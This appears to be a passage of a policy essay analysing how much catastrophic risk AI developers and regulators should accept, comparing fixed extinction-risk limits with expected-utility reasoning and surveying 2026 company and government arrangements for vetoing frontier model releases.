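AI companies publish safety policies without stating how much risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed the policies of twelve companies. No company stated an acceptable combination of probability and severity, and none documented how it had decided what to tolerate. OpenAI, for example, counted harm as severe if it killed or badly injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

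A company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk, which depends on the safeguards it chooses. Outsiders can't easily check that level or notice if the company later accepts more risk. Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, not behaviour, so a company could be more careful in practice than its policy requires.

They also found that OpenAI and Anthropic had clauses that let the companies judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its requirements if another company had already built an equally dangerous system without similar protection. This can make sense for one company, because its own release would then add little danger. But if every company has such a clause, the least cautious one can lower the standard for all of them, and society gets the cutoff in the top row of the table even though each company has a safety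 policy.

### Why a fixed limit conflicts with expected utility

A single risk limit for every release does not account for differences in their benefits. In Jones's model, a planner with γ = 2 accepts up to a 4.9% risk of extinction for faster growth, but up to 29% if AI also halves mortality. A legal limit of 15% would allow a release that brings only growth at a 10% risk, which the planner values at 95 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the status quo is 100. It would forbid a release that also halves mortality at a 20% risk, which the planner values at 113. A limit of 4.9% would prevent the first mistake and a limit of 29% would prevent the second, but no single limit would prevent both.

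Fixed limits also violate the independence axiom. Suppose the limit is 5%. Society must then refuse a release that carries an 8% risk, even if its benefits are huge. But tossing a coin to decide whether to go ahead carries only a 4% risk, so society can accept that. If the coin favours the release, the risk is 8% again, and the limit stops society from carrying out the plan it accepted.

Koessler and colleagues' answer is to take account of benefits when setting the limit. Maritime regulators do this by calculating the ratio of risk to revenue in aviation and applying it to shipping. This is reasonable for ships, which bring broadly similar benefits, but it would work less well for AI. One AI system might write advertisements and another might cure cancer, and company revenue can leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery.

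Many safety regulators also limit how often accidents may kill at least a given number of people, with the limit depending on that number. *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (Evans and Verlander, 1997) criticised such limits as inconsistent and recommended minimising the average harm, or expected disutility, instead.

*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives an example. Suppose accidents that kill *n* or more people may happen at most 1/*n* times a year. One system kills ten people once every ten years and another kills 100 people once a century, so each is at the limit. If a regulator assesses them together and doubles the limit because there are two, accidents that kill at least ten people happen 0.11 times a year, which is only 55% of the new limit of 0.2. Two systems that each exceeded the original limit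 by half would therefore fail separately but pass together. A limit on average harm avoids this problem because averages add. Each of the original systems kills one person a year on average, and together they kill two.

A limit on extinction alone involves only one death toll, so it avoids this inconsistency. But developers could still divide a dangerous project into several releases that each meet the limit, as in Häggström's example of 35 releases. American rocket regulators used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, but replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. AI regulators could similarly set one limit for all the releases in a year.

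The formula for a limit also reflects an attitude to risk. The Dutch nuclear limit becomes 100 times stricter for each tenfold rise in the number of deaths. Extended to eight billion deaths, it would allow a yearly extinction risk of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³. If it became just ten times stricter at each step, the allowed risk would be 800 million times higher. Nobody designed the formula for extinction, but anyone who adapts such a limit for AI has to choose how quickly it tightens as the number of deaths rises.

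### Why people might want a fixed limit anyway

People can agree on a limit without agreeing on utilities. If the law sets a limit of 1.9%, all three groups prefer any permitted growth-only release to the status quo. They don't have to decide whose gains matter more or have the same reasons for supporting the limit. One person may want a strict limit because they care about future generations, while another may distrust the companies' estimates.

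This works only for low limits, though. The groups disagree about any limit between 1.9% and 35%, just as they disagree about the release. The survey by Schuett and colleagues has a similar weakness as evidence of agreement, because it is much easier to agree that there should be a limit than to agree on a number.

Fixed limits also help when companies exaggerate the benefits. Suppose a company says that its system will halve mortality, at a 20% risk of extinction. The planner with γ = 2 values the release at 113 if the company is right, but at 84 if the system brings only growth. The planner should approve only if they are at least 56% confident in the company's claim. A regulator who can't tell accurate claims from exaggerated ones may do better with a strict limit, even when judged by expected utility.

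A law could set different risk limits for different kinds of benefit, such as a low limit for systems that mainly raise incomes and a higher one where there is strong evidence that a system lengthens lives. In the three-group example, everyone would accept a 1.9% risk for growth alone and a 26.5% risk if AI also halved mortality. Separate limits would keep most of the simplicity of a single fixed limit and avoid its worst conflict with expected utility. But voters like those in the SARA survey might insist on a far lower limit for both kinds of benefit.

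### Who can stop an AI system in 2026?

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. Formally, companies still decide for themselves, as in the top row of the table. But the same month, the Commerce Department's export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

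If the government can stop any release, the effective cutoff is the lower of the company's and the government's. For the developers and regulators in the three-group example, that would be 4.9%. Outsiders can't tell what the real figure is. The Information reported in November that officials would not give details of the arrangement (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

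A company can also restrain itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. These steps make Anthropic's own systems safer, but have little effect on the overall cutoff if less cautious companies carry on. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

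Amodei also proposed a law that would let the government block risky training, giving officials an explicit veto they could use before a dangerous system exists. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can afford mandatory testing more easily than new ones. That is a good reason to design the tests carefully, but it doesn't determine how much risk to accept.

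Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. In October, safety advocates objected to a draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). This rule is closer to the bottom row of the table, because officials and a judge would both have to agree to stop a release.

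The default matters even more if the government is slow. Amodei's earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. A slow government has hardly any veto if a company may proceed unless officials object in time, but slowness strengthens the veto if the company must wait for an answer. Amodei's November plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, which would at least give officials time to object.

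An American veto would also bind only developers that the United States can control. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when everyone follows national law, the unilateralist's curse can reappear between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a project is the most likely to allow it. If the United States refused every release above a 1.9% risk, but another country able to build the same system allowed risks up to 35%, the effective cutoff for the world would be 35%.
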